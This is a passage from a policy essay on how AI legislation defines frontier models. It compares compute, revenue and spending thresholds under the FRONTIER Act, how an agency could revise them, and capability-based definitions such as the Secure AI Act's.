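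The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of inflation, costs and advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Like a revenue test, this revision clause could only remove companies from the law. Better algorithms are the best reason to lower the compute threshold, but Congress would have to pass a new law to cover dangerous models trained with less compute.

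Giving an agency more freedom has risks. Developers plan big training runs long in advance, and a threshold changed mid-run could change their duties at short notice. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by delaying any change for at least 180 days and applying it only to later obligations. Khan warns that an agency that keeps rewriting its own standards is open to influence from the companies that know most about the technology. Public consultation and a duty to give reasons reduce that danger, but they take time.

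Ball and Ramakrishnan's deeper criticism is that even a well-run agency that constantly updated a compute threshold would be adjusting a measure that becomes less informative each year, if more capability comes from inference or new training methods. Revision can fix a badly set threshold more easily than a poor choice of measure. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer changes because companies change more slowly than models.

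That seems right for the next few years, but a dollar threshold also goes out of date. If a bank spends $100 million a year on AI research and increases its budget by 50 percent annually, it will pass $1 billion within six years, probably without coming near the frontier. A law could combine a spending test that the legislature revisits every few years with a compute threshold that an agency reviews each year and can raise or lower. The spending test would keep the leading companies covered while the compute threshold was out of date.

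### Definitions based on capability

A more direct approach is to define a frontier model by what it can do. Google wants a standard based on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic and ARI expect a capability-based definition to become useful later.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would start with such a definition. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes the bill as covering a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security or public safety. A board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the tests and reassess them periodically. Providers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model at least 21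 days before releasing it.

Unlike the compute, revenue and spending tests above, this would cover a dangerous model trained with 10^24 operations by a company with no revenue and a $20 million research budget. But it does poorly on California's first two criteria. A developer can't be sure before training a model what it will be able to do, and the words "could be modified" leave the answer uncertain even after training. Secrecy adds to the uncertainty. The Center for American Progress reports that the Trump administration finalized a voluntary framework for the most capable models in August 2026 without publishing it, so outsiders can't check which models it covers.

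Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability trigger gives developers a reason not to test for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. Regulators could run the tests themselves, but they can't test every model, so they would still need a simple measure, such as compute or spending, to choose which ones to examine.
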